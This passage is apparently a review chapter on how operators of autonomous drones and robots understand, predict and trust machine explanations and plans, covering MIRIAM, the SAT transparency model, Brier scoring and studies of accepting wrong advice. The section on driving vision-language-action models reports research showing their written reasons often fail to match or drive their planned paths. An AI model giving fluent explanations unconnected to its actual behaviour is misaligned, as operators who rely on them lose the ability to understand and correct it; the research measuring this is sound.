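*Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) studied answers to questions such as "Why is the vehicle spiralling up?" MIRIAM could reply that the vehicle might be getting a GPS fix or moving to a safe depth, and give a level of confidence for each reason. The 21 participants, all specialists in underwater vehicles, watched videos with one of three styles of explanation. Those who saw several brief reasons rated the improvement in their understanding at 5.9 out of 7, compared with 5.3 for several detailed reasons and 5.0 for one detailed reason.

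Listing several reasons makes sense when the vehicle has sent too little data to decide between them. In one video, the most likely reason changed as more data arrived, and people who had seen only the first reason had no warning that it might be wrong. But participants rated their own understanding, and nobody checked whether they had understood correctly. *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (2020), a later paper on MIRIAM, describes the improvement as marginal.

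### Understanding or a plausible story

People can become more confident without understanding any better. In *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Robb, Liu and Hastie, 2023), 238 members of the public watched videos of a simulated inspection robot failing its task. They chose the cause from a list, read an explanation from the robot, then chose again, rating their confidence each time.

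Some explanations described only what the robot had done, for example that it left its starting point, slowed to a stop and couldn't continue. These made people significantly more confident than a message that restated the robot's goal, but no better at identifying the fault and, if anything, slightly worse. Explanations that included the circumstances, such as low power, improved both confidence and accuracy.

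That improvement is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks, because someone who has just read that the robot was "low on power" can choose "low battery" from a list without understanding anything about the robot. Testers therefore need to ask about something the explanation leaves out. For example, after an operator reads that C turned because of closed airspace, testers could ask whether C will return to its old route if the airspace reopens.

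*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar approach for language models. Participants see a model's answer to one question and guess how it will answer another, then guess again after reading the model's explanation. They are asked to predict the model's answer even if they think it will be wrong, which separates knowledge of the model from knowledge of the subject. An equivalent test for C would describe a new closure and ask operators how C would respond, both before and after they are given its explanation.

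Testers can also include some false explanations. In a simulator, C might cite an airspace closure that the map shows is well behind it. Suppose operators accept 90% of the true explanations and 80% of the false ones. If accepting a true explanation counts as a hit and accepting a false one counts as a false alarm, d′ = 1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44, so the operators can barely tell the two apart. If the test had included only true explanations, the 90% acceptance rate would have looked like understanding.

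### When a fluent explanation is wrong

Language models can produce convincing reasons that have little to do with what a vehicle does. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested four driving models that take in camera pictures, write a reason and plan a path. One of them, Alpamayo-1.5, wrote that it would move left or right in 155 scenes, but its planned path ended on the stated side in only 71 of them (46%). Some of these mismatches may be harmless, since a small move to the left on a road that bends right could still end on the right. But in one scene, erasing an object from the pictures changed the model's written decision from "nudge right" to "nudge left", while its path stayed almost the same.

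A model's stated decision may not explain its action, even when the two agree. Another model, AutoVLA, went the way it had stated in 187 of 202 scenes. Yet its path hardly changed when Manalu and colleagues replaced its stated decision with one from a different scene. Beyond the effect of simple rewording, the replacement changed the path only about 0.5% as much as blanking the cameras did.

Other tests had similar results. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), Song, Huai and colleagues found that removing the written reasoning made little difference to the quality of driving plans. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave models contradictory reasons to brake hard, turn or accelerate in the same scene. The models planned nearly identical paths as long as they had the camera pictures or the car's recent movements.

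If drone C used a model of this kind, testers couldn't treat its own explanation as the correct answer to "Why did C turn?" They would have to rerun the simulation without the closure. If C still turned, the closure wasn't the reason, even if the explanation sounded sensible.

These experiments tested models rather than operators, and studies with people have mostly collected opinions. *Chat with UAV* (2025) showed 60 people with a background in drones or robots clips of each control system and asked which they preferred. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) asked users of a robotic guide dog how good its explanations were and how much they trusted it. A fluent but false explanation could do well on both measures.

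People react to explanations they recognise as wrong. In a simulated driving study of 232 people, *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman and Kirsh, 2024) found that errors in a car's explanations lowered passengers' ratings of its driving, although the driving was identical. Unrecognised errors are more dangerous, and there is less evidence about their effects. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) assumes that a well-written but false account misleads the operator who reads it, and acknowledges that it did not test this. The survey team could test it by giving some operators a false reason for C's turn and others no reason, then comparing how many in each group find the real cause.

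## Prediction: whether the operator can say what happens next

An operator may understand why drone C has turned and still not know where it will go next. Prediction covers at least four questions, and an operator can answer one well and another badly.

| What the operator predicts | Drone B, flying home without a link | Drone D, short of battery |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's next action | Will B climb before it heads home? | Will D start another survey line? |
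| Its future position or resources | Where will B be in two minutes? | How much charge will D have at the end of this line? |
| What would happen if conditions changed | What would B do if its link came back halfway home? | Could D still get home if the operator waited two more minutes? |
| Events in its surroundings | Will another aircraft cross B's path? | Will the wind strengthen before D turns into it? |

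Predicting the next action mostly requires knowing the vehicle's rules and settings. B's next action, for example, depends on its timer. One pilot quoted in NASA slides set the time-out just short of the full mission length. A colleague who took over expecting the usual 30 seconds would have been badly wrong.

Predicting D's charge is mostly arithmetic, but the charge also depends on the wind, which D's software may have no data on. An operator who has read the weather forecast might therefore predict the charge better than the software can. Questions about changed conditions are the hardest to check in a real flight, because the change may never happen. If B's link stays down all the way home, nobody finds out whether the operator knew what B would have done if the link had come back.

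### Recording the forecast first

People easily convince themselves afterwards that they saw something coming, so the operator has to commit to a forecast before anybody knows the outcome. Testers also have to fix how far ahead the operator must predict. In one experiment in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), participants saw 20 steps of another person's recorded behaviour and then predicted the next five actions. Everyone had the same evidence and predicted equally far ahead, so their scores were comparable.

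For the survey, the decision should determine how far ahead operators are asked to predict, just as it determines the deadlines. When D is four minutes from its point of no return, predicting its charge ten seconds ahead is too short-range to help, and predicting it for the end of the afternoon would mostly test knowledge of the weather.

The question shouldn't require more detail than the decision does. *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave* (2024) argues that people recognise broad patterns in a robot's movement and use them to predict roughly what it will do. An operator may know that C will pass north of the closed airspace without knowing the coordinates of its next turn. That may be enough if the operator only needs to keep A out of C's way.

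A correct forecast may lead the operator to prevent the event it predicts, as with D's point of no return. In a simulator, testers can solve this by freezing the flight, recording the forecast and running two copies from that moment. The operator continues with one copy while the other runs without intervention, and the testers score the forecast against the second copy. They can answer the questions about changed conditions in the same way, by restoring B's link halfway home in a third copy.

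### Scoring a probability

For a yes-or-no event, the operator gives a probability and the testers calculate the Brier score, the squared gap between that probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (*q* − *o*)²

Here *q* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An operator who gives a 0.9 probability that B will be home by 14:20 scores 0.01 if it is and 0.81 if it isn't. An operator who answers 0.5 to every question always scores 0.25.

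A mean score is hard to interpret without a baseline, because some flights are easier to predict than others. A simple baseline assumes that each vehicle keeps doing what it is doing. Suppose testers ask 100 times whether a drone will leave its present course within two minutes, and it does so 20 times. The baseline gives every change a probability of zero, so it scores 1 on those 20 questions and 0 on the rest, for a mean of 0.20. If the operators' mean score is 0.12, their skill is

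1 − 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.40

Their error was 40% lower than the baseline's. A skill of zero means they matched the baseline, and a negative skill means they did worse.

The operators' skill score depends heavily on the baseline. A baseline that gave every change a 20% probability would score 0.16, and the operators' skill would fall to 1 − 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.25. Testers should therefore choose the baseline before the trial. They should also report each drone separately, because the baseline is hard to beat on A, which keeps flying as planned, and easy to beat on B.

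Calibration is whether stated probabilities match how often things happen. Of the events an operator rates as 80% likely, about 80% should occur. In the example above, an operator who gave every drone a 20% chance of turning would be perfectly calibrated but would never identify the one about to turn. Calibration also takes a lot of data to measure. If only six of 10 events rated at 80% occur, the operator may be overconfident, but a perfectly calibrated operator would see six or fewer occur about 12% of the time.

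### Scoring a position or a quantity

Testers can measure the distance between where the operator expected B to be and where it was. Splitting this error into distance along the route and distance to the side helps show what the operator got wrong. An operator whose forecast is 300 metres too far along the right route has misjudged B's speed or when it turned, while one whose forecast is 300 metres to the side has the wrong route in mind.

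If B turns straight back at 15 metres a second, then after two minutes the baseline is wrong by 3.6 kilometres, because it puts B 1,800 metres beyond the turning point when B is actually 1,800 metres behind it. An operator could easily beat that baseline and still send somebody to look for B in the wrong place. Skill is therefore useful for comparing interfaces, but the operator's forecast must also meet the tolerance for the decision.

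Testers should also ask for a range that the operator is 80% sure contains the answer. If only half of the outcomes fall inside these ranges, the operator is overconfident. But an operator who says that D will land with between 0% and 100% of its charge is always right, so testers should also report how wide the ranges are. One score that combines accuracy and width is the width of the 80% range plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Lower scores are better. If D lands with 3% charge, a range of 5% to 15% scores 10 + 10 × 2 = 30, while a range of 0% to 20% scores better, at 20, because it contains the outcome.

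*Building Mental Models through Preview of Autopilot Behaviors* (2021) instead used participants' confidence to weight their timing errors when they predicted a simulated car's lane changes. People who had previewed the autopilot's behaviour did better on this measure, but each group had only five people. Weighting also lets participants reduce their error by claiming little confidence in the hard cases, whereas giving a wider range worsens their score.

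### Good forecasts and bad luck

A sensible forecast can score badly because of bad luck. Suppose the operator gives vehicle B a 90% chance of arriving by 14:20, but a sudden storm makes it late. The Brier score is 0.81, where 0 is best and 1 is worst, although the forecast may have been as good as the evidence allowed.

To separate judgement from luck, testers can run the simulation 1,000 times from the moment of the forecast, varying the wind and other things the operator couldn't have known. If B arrives on time in 880 runs, the best available forecast was 0.88, and the operator was very close. More generally, if the true probability is *p* and the operator states *q*, the Brier score averages

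(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first part is the operator's error, here only 0.0004. The second part, here about 0.106, comes from chance, and no operator could have avoided it. Under this formula, operators get the best average score by stating the probability they believe, so they have no reason to exaggerate.

The same calculation also shows when an operator's good score came from luck. If an operator gives D a 90% chance of getting home when the simulated chance is 10%, and a freak tailwind gets D home, the operator's Brier score is 0.01 but the error in judgement is still 0.64.

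Without such a calculation, people tend to judge a decision by how it turned out. In a study described in PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*, participants read about pilots who took off into the same conditions. Participants rated the pilots' decisions as worse when the flight ended in a crash than when it was uneventful, and treated close calls much like uneventful flights. A design team could make the same mistake when it reviews a trial. It might also blame bad luck for every poor score, so the testers should decide beforehand what to vary in the simulations, and publish the ordinary Brier scores as well.

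### Route previews

A route preview uses a line or arrows to show where a vehicle is about to go. Both interfaces in the robot dog experiment by Qu and colleagues had one that extended 4.5 metres ahead of the robot, but participants still found prediction difficult. Among phone users, the odds of correctly answering a prediction question about the robot were about a quarter of the odds for a perception question.

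The preview may have been too short to answer the questions. Two of the three were about which region of the room the robot would go to next, and the arrows may not have reached that far. Participants also had few other clues, because half of the ten tables were decoys to stop them guessing where they would be sent. A designer should therefore match the length of a preview to the decisions the operator has to make. A line showing the next 10 seconds of C's flight wouldn't help an operator who needs 30 seconds to move A out of the way.

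A preview can also expose a vehicle's mistake. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself but failed to respond to six hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and gave no warning. One group saw a green line showing the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds. Another saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. During a failure, the hazard could have no box around it, or the green line could run straight through the hazard.

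Drivers who saw the green line alone rated their trust in the car about 16 points higher than drivers with no display, on a scale where the average rating was 46. They did not rate their own awareness significantly higher; only drivers who saw the boxes alone did. The type of display had no significant overall effect on whether drivers took over in time, but with 12 drivers per group the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

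Higher trust is worrying because the car had just failed six times. Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays helped drivers take over by improving their awareness, but drivers rated their own awareness after each event, and those who had just avoided a pedestrian had good reason to think they had been paying attention. Asking drivers before each hazard where the car would be in four seconds would have been a better test of prediction.

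### Timelines and alternative plans

Timelines show when things will happen, which is hard to see on a map. In *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013), participants supervised four simulated drones with and without a timeline. They did better with it on all 12 types of task, and significantly better on eight. The timeline also let them give commands, for example by dragging a new mission onto a drone's bar, whereas without it they had to work through several windows. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from easier controls rather than better prediction.

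In another experiment that Ruff and Calhoun describe, people answered questions best when the timeline scrolled fairly quickly past a fixed line marking the present. The advantage over a line that moved across a fixed timeline was clearest for questions about planning. Whether the timeline was horizontal or vertical made no significant difference.

Showing operators more about what is coming can worsen their performance. Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee, in *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*, gave 12 people a 15-minute timeline for four simulated military drones. For some of them, the software also highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and recommended which target to postpone. When plans changed often, these participants performed significantly worse than those with the plain timeline.

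Participants spent too much effort on problems that might never happen. The software's predictions were less reliable 15 minutes ahead than five, but the highlighting didn't show the difference. They repeatedly asked for delays to clear conflicts predicted far in advance while neglecting drones that needed immediate attention. In the survey, a bright warning that A and C might both need attention in 15 minutes could likewise distract the operator from D.

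Cummings and colleagues then built a "what if" display, which let operators see how postponing a target would change the schedule before they asked for the delay. In a second experiment with 15 people, those who saw the effects on one drone at a time performed best. Those who saw the effects on all four did no better than people with only a timeline. They also switched the preview on and off about twice as often as the one-drone group, apparently because they had trouble working out what had changed.

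This suggests giving the survey operator a simple comparison of D's expected charge on landing if it turns back now or after the current line. The same approach would be risky for C without a separate check for conflicts, because a preview of C alone wouldn't show its new route crossing A's. Neither experiment measured forecasts directly. The researchers rated awareness partly from missed targets and flights into dangerous areas, so their ratings overlap heavily with performance.

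*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) proposes showing fighter pilots whole alternative plans side by side. Each plan has its own routes, task times and expected chance of success, which is 40% for the current plan in one example. Fighter pilots have yet to evaluate the design. Testers would also need to check how well calibrated the percentages are, because a pilot who relies on a badly calibrated one will make a bad forecast however well the display presents it.

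### Showing uncertainty

An uncertainty range should help when a single number looks more certain than it is. If the display predicts that D will land with 6% charge, the operator may assume that D will land safely. A range of 0% to 12% shows that D may run out of charge first. The experiments with timelines and route previews didn't compare displays with and without such ranges, so they don't show how much the ranges help.

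*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. People may ask robots that run on general-purpose learned models to do jobs the robots have never tried. In an online study, 101 people judged whether such a robot would complete various household tasks, then watched a video of the attempt. Sometimes they first saw an estimate of the robot's chance of success, a description of how it might fail, or its record on a similar task.

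Only the estimated chance of success significantly improved participants' predictions, and with it they were right 61.9% of the time. Someone who predicted success every time would probably have done slightly better, because the robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average. This comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because the researchers inferred their predictions from confidence ratings and counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure. Asking for a probability would have avoided this problem and let the researchers calculate a Brier score.

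### When the screen gives the answer

Operators can repeat a displayed forecast as easily as they can repeat a label. If the screen shows "B ARRIVES 14:20", a correct answer to "When will B arrive?" doesn't show that the operator would notice if the displayed time were wrong.

A participant who knows nothing about robots can still show skill by copying the displayed success rates. In Sheidlower and colleagues' study, these rates averaged 66%, with a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points. A participant who always answered 66% would have an expected Brier score of about 0.22. One who repeated the displayed rate for each task would score about 0.17, which is a skill of 0.24.

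Testers can use the display's own forecast as a second baseline. If operators and the display both score 0.12, the operators may only be reading the forecast off the screen. Testers can check this by making the forecast wrong in some trials. For example, D's predicted landing charge might ignore a headwind shown elsewhere on the screen. An operator who understands the prediction should give a lower figure, while one who is only reading will repeat the display's.

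Another solution is to ask about situations the display doesn't cover. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) taught people how two simulated robots behaved, then asked them to predict the robots' actions in unfamiliar layouts. One robot delivered packages while avoiding mud and benefiting from recharging stations. Narayan drew the mud and the stations as coloured shapes, so participants had to learn their effects rather than guess them. People who worked out what the robot was trying to gain or avoid made the best predictions. The survey team could draw a new block of closed airspace and ask which way C would go round it.

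### Vehicles that adapt or learn

Prediction is harder when a vehicle's behaviour changes. Ruff and Calhoun describe automation that took over more of an image-checking task when the operator was doing badly and less when they were doing well. This improved performance, but the number and timing of the changes varied considerably, even for the same person. To predict what such a system will do next, operators have to know how well they are doing.

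Learned behaviour causes a different problem, because there may be no simple rule for the operator to know. Suppose C uses a learned model to replan. In 100 simulations that look the same to the operator, it passes north of the closed airspace 60 times and south 40 times. The best forecast is 60% for north, with an average Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Training the operator more wouldn't help much. Showing C's route as soon as its software has chosen one would help, provided C then keeps to it.

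Designers can also make the vehicle itself easier to predict. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends making both normal and recovery behaviour predictable, and using displays or other signals to clear up any remaining ambiguity. It suggests collecting examples of the movements people would choose or approve of in a given situation. Before programming B's return, the survey team could ask several operators to draw the route they would expect. If nearly all of them drew a climb followed by a straight line home, B could fly that route unless there was a good reason not to. An operator who lost contact with B would then have a fair chance of knowing where to look.

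## Whether showing reasons and plans helps

Transparency means showing a vehicle's state, reasons, plans and uncertainty, for example by drawing C's new route on the map as soon as its software has chosen one. Experiments have given mixed results on whether transparency helps operators, although seeing more of this information should help them understand more. Some experiments found that it improved decisions, and others found no clear difference. In a few, the extra information made people more willing to accept bad advice.

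### Three levels of display

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) presents a model of the same name (SAT), which sorts the information a display can show into three levels. An "agent" here is a machine or program that chooses its own actions, such as drone C. The table gives invented examples for C.

| Level | What the display shows | Example for drone C |
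|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed actions | C is replanning and will take the route drawn on the map |
| 2 | Reasons and constraints | The airspace ahead has closed, and a detour to the south would use too much charge |
| 3 | Predicted outcomes, chance of success and uncertainty | C will miss two survey lines and land with 18% to 26% of its charge |

The levels follow Endsley's perception, comprehension and prediction, but they describe what is on the screen, not what the operator knows. If the screen shows a forecast of C's charge at landing, it is a level 3 display even if the operator never looks at the forecast. An experienced operator with only a level 1 display may still predict the charge correctly. Testers therefore can't tell whether operators can predict by checking that the display contains a prediction.

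Chen and colleagues suggest that a display could also skip the level that gives reasons, since an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. Nobody had tested this when Bhaskara reviewed the evidence in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (2017).

Chen and colleagues want operators to accept the automation's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, so a useful experiment has to include some wrong advice. They don't expect transparency simply to increase trust, since an operator should trust C less if a better display reveals that it often replans badly. They expect extra information to increase workload because operators have more to read, although software can offset this by doing some of the calculations.

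### A robot travelling with soldiers

Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) ran an early test of the model in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*. They asked 45 students to monitor a simulated ground robot moving with a squad of soldiers, and gave each group of 15 a different display.

The first group saw four icons for the robot's sensing, battery, mechanical condition and communications, which turned green, yellow or red. The second group also saw coloured regions on the map. Red might mean possible shelling, jammed communications or rough ground, and green meant favourable conditions. Boyce and colleagues call this "reasoning information", although it showed the causes of the robot's difficulties more than its reasoning. The third group saw all of this plus a forecast of the four icons at the end of the route. Fainter regions marked uncertain information.

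Each student watched six scenarios and answered eight queries, 18 times each. The table shows the average scores for seven of them.

| Query | Status only | Status and regions | Status, regions, forecast and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are green now? | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| Which resources fell last? | 79% | 87% | 76% |
| Which resource is of least concern? | 82% | 78% | 77% |
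| When did the robot's status last change? | 60% | 63% | 64% |
| How many hazard zones are visible? | 61% | 88% | 89% |
| Which hazard did the robot last cross? | 37% | 79% | 81% |
| Why did the resources fall? | 31% | 86% | 79% |

The last three queries show large differences, but the first group's display didn't contain the answers. Boyce and colleagues thought it unfair to count these queries and left them out when comparing all three groups. They also dropped the eighth query, about how many times the robot had stopped for questions, because the spread of scores differed too much between groups.

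On the remaining four queries, the groups averaged 78.2%, 78.4% and 76.0%. The groups differed significantly in a combined test of the four (p = 0.014), but none of the follow-up comparisons between groups was significant. A separate comparison of the second and third groups on six queries showed almost no difference (p = 0.98). Boyce and colleagues nevertheless say the results partly supported their prediction that awareness would rise with each level.

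None of the queries was about what would happen next, so the forecast could do little to help the students answer them. The students also seem to have ignored it. When Boyce and colleagues asked the third group which parts of the display were useful, 12 named the current status icons and nobody named the forecast icons.

On one trust questionnaire, scored from 11 to 77, average trust rose from 57.2 to 60.7 in the group shown status and regions and fell slightly in the other two groups. These changes differed just significantly between the groups (p = 0.045), but follow-up comparisons found no significant difference between any two displays. A second questionnaire, also given before and after, showed no such effect. Ratings of workload and usability didn't differ significantly either.

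The abstract still mentions the "potential of agent transparency displays to improve Soldier trust and situation awareness". The experiment only weakly supports this, and its participants weren't soldiers. It also isn't good evidence that transparency fails, because with 15 people per group, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about one standard deviation, which is very large. Boyce and colleagues suggest treating the study as a pilot.

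Bhaskara describes a later experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues with the same kind of robot. They compared four displays, adding the robot's reasoning, then its predicted outcomes, then its uncertainty. One to three red blocks showed the robot's predicted resource use, and a half-transparent block marked use that might not occur. The simulation paused when the robot met an obstacle, and participants answered questions about all three levels of awareness.

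Perception scores didn't differ between the displays. Comprehension scores were highest with predicted outcomes, and significantly higher than with reasoning alone. Prediction scores were also highest with predicted outcomes, and significantly higher than with either simpler display. So adding level 3 information improved comprehension as well as prediction, perhaps because knowing an action's predicted outcome helps explain why the robot chose it. However, participants may have scored higher on prediction only because they remembered the forecast.

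Bhaskara interprets the results as a sign that too much information can overwhelm people, because the display that showed uncertainty did not do significantly better than the simpler ones. But it also did not differ significantly from the display with predicted outcomes alone, so the experiment doesn't establish that showing uncertainty made awareness worse.

### Better decisions

In other experiments, software recommends a plan and participants accept or reject it. These experiments measure decisions, so they may find an improvement without asking participants what they know.

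In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had participants direct several uncrewed vehicles on 24 missions, eight with each of three displays. The software recommended plan A and offered plan B as an alternative. In three of every eight missions, plan A was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions. The first display showed only the plans. The second added reasons, such as each vehicle's speed and sensor coverage, and the third added notes about uncertainty, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

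The first two rows below come from Bhaskara's account of the results. The third combines them, weighted by how often participants received right and wrong advice.

| Outcome | Plans only | Plus reasons | Plus uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Made the right choice overall | 68% | 80% | 86% |

Reasons helped participants with both correct and wrong advice. When participants were also shown uncertainty, they accepted correct advice about as often but rejected wrong advice much more often. A note about fog, for example, may have prompted them to check a plan that depended on speed.

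Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, ran a larger experiment with a less encouraging result. They gave 131 students 200 missions each. In each mission, the students had up to 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles based on travel time, fuel, how easily others could detect the vehicle, and conditions such as rain. The software's recommendation was right 75% of the time. A simple display showed how much weight the software gave to each factor. A fuller one also showed which vehicle the software rated better on each factor and how it had calculated the scores.

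With the fuller display, students accepted 91% of correct recommendations, up from 86% with the simple display. They rejected 73% of wrong ones, compared with 72% before. The sensitivity index d′, which measures how well they told good advice from bad, rose from 1.81 to 2.15. This improvement should have led them to reject more bad advice, but they also became more inclined to agree with any recommendation, which offset it.

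Stowers and colleagues also tested displays for supervising several vehicles. In a 2016 experiment described by Bhaskara, even the simplest display gave reasons. A second display added each plan's projected success, and a third also added uncertainty. Participants accepted correct advice most often with the third display but rated it the least usable. Stowers and colleagues gave no statistics showing whether these differences were significant. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) reports results from a simulated base-defence task. Tatasciore and colleagues cite these results as evidence that transparency helps people use advice more accurately without slowing their decisions or increasing their workload.

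Studies have mostly not found the increase in workload that Chen and colleagues expected. Selkowitz and colleagues found no difference in workload between their four displays, and Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time. Tatasciore and colleagues' students made correct decisions faster with the fuller display, in 10.7 seconds instead of 11.7, and reported slightly less effort. One likely reason is that the fuller display did some of their arithmetic.

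The effects on trust are less consistent. Mercado and colleagues found that participants trusted the software's decisions more when it showed reasons and uncertainty than when it showed plans alone, but found no difference in trust in its analysis of information. Selkowitz and colleagues found that trust was higher when the display included predicted outcomes, but trust with the display that also showed uncertainty did not differ significantly from trust with the others. In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment, trust rose from 2.41 to 2.60 out of 5, but the students still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations.

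### When more information makes bad advice convincing

In some experiments, people accepted more wrong advice when they had more information. Tatasciore and colleagues cite one from 2021, by Bhaskara and colleagues. Greater transparency made its participants more inclined to agree with the software and worse at telling good advice from bad, which is the opposite of what Chen and colleagues intended.

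Wright and colleagues found that even one extra line of information can lead people to accept more wrong suggestions. In their 2016 experiment, which Bhaskara reviews, participants guided a convoy while software suggested changes of route. Participants who saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, accepted significantly fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw none. Another group also saw how old the report was, for example one hour, and accepted significantly more wrong suggestions than the group shown only the reason. The extra line may have created ambiguity, because participants were not told whether an hour-old report was still reliable. A single line is unlikely to have overloaded them.

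A confidence rating can also mislead. For about half of their students, Tatasciore and colleagues labelled each of the software's recommendations "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", which the students had learned meant 90% and 60%. The ratings made no overall difference to accuracy, although students used them. They rejected 74% of the wrong recommendations marked "somewhat confident" but only 64% of those marked "highly confident". Trusting the more confident recommendations was reasonable, but it made students less likely to catch the rare ones that were wrong.

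Recommendations may discourage people from checking the information that comes with them. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) gave 142 students no extra information, a moderate amount or a lot. Each student completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. Those given extra information also had to judge whether it was accurate, which is close to a comprehension query about the software.

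Students chose vehicles more accurately and quickly with recommendations, but were worse at recognising inaccurate information. Without recommendations, they examined the information more closely, but having more information didn't significantly improve their choices. If a team removed C's recommended route to make operators think harder, the operators might therefore check the information better but choose worse routes.

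### What the reviews found

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) is a broader review than Bhaskara's, which covered five studies. A search of three databases for work published from 2000 to early January 2021 found 1,575 separate papers, of which 17 met the review's criteria. About half of the 17 concerned military tasks, and eight used the SAT model.

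They found a promising effect on awareness and performance, without added workload, when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised agents. They were less confident about the effect when people only monitored agents. Results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers had built the extra information into the main display.

The review has two limitations. It excluded technical reports, such as the one by Boyce and colleagues. If researchers are more likely to publish successful experiments in journals, this exclusion makes transparency look better. The review also recorded whether each experiment found an increase, a decrease or no effect, without combining the sizes of the effects. A small experiment can easily miss a real increase in workload, so several findings of "no effect" don't establish that transparency adds no workload.

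Most of the experiments described here used students or simplified tasks. In a later experiment, reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, van de Merwe and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Tatasciore and colleagues include this experiment among several studies of experts that generally support the view that operators perform better with transparency.

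The 2025 *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* covers 100 studies of autonomous ships published between 2015 and March 2025. Not all are experiments on transparency, since they include work on regulation, ship design and safety analysis as well as interfaces. The review finds that remote operators' unsafe actions are likely to arise mainly during handovers and emergencies. It doesn't calculate an average effect of transparency on awareness.

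Its main proposal is an interface that estimates the operator's mental state and adjusts what it explains and when. A busy operator might at first see only the risk of collision, and later the navigation rule behind the ship's turn. This could prevent overload, but only if the estimate is accurate, and accuracy was the weakness of Smith and colleagues' physiological models.

Letting operators choose how much information they see avoids that problem but may not help much. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, but letting them choose the amount of information made them no more accurate than a fixed setting did.

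### Why the results differ

Experiments described as adding reasons or uncertainty may give participants very different information. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the supporting information was always correct even when the recommendation was wrong, so participants could use it to catch the mistake. In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment, the display repeated the software's errors. If the software had left out rain, its calculation had no rain symbol, and students had to notice the omission by comparing the calculation with the map. This may be why only Mercado and colleagues found a large improvement in rejecting wrong advice. If drone C's software has an outdated airspace map, a detailed explanation based on that map could make a bad route look well justified.

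The results also depend on whether operators need the added information to answer the queries. Boyce and colleagues showed students a forecast but asked about the present, while Selkowitz and colleagues asked about predicted outcomes and found an improvement. Asking about something only one display contains is also a mistake, as in the query about why the robot's resources fell. If the survey team adds C's reasons, it should ask a question that operators could answer with either display but that the reasons should make easier, such as which other drones the closure will affect.

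Reliability affects how people use the information. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff and colleagues (2023) tested two levels of transparency in both more and less reliable software. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, greater transparency helped people reject wrong advice from the less reliable software. It did not stop them from accepting wrong advice from the more reliable software, perhaps because they saw little need to check it.

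Reliability also changes the overall score, even if people behave the same way. Suppose a new display raises acceptance of C's good routes from 80% to 92% but lowers rejection of its bad routes from 70% to 50%. If 95% of its routes are good, the share of correct decisions rises from 79.5% to 89.9%. If only 60% are good, it falls slightly, from 76.0% to 75.2%. Even in the first case, operators would accept 25 bad routes in every 1,000 proposals instead of 15. If one bad route could destroy a drone, the higher overall score might not justify using the display.

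Finally, people need time to read and check the information. Tatasciore and colleagues allowed 25 seconds for each decision, and Gegoff and colleagues allowed 60 in their 2025 experiment. Students in both experiments dealt with one mission at a time. In one of Wright and colleagues' 2015 experiments, people directing soldiers and a robot spent longer at each checkpoint when the display gave reasons. Adding predictions led them to use more fuel than with reasons alone.

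In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, Tatasciore and Loft studied decisions made under time pressure. Greater transparency again improved accuracy, but mostly because people accepted correct advice more often, and it made them more inclined to agree with the automation. In a 2023 experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues added a second task, and greater transparency again made decisions more accurate but not faster.

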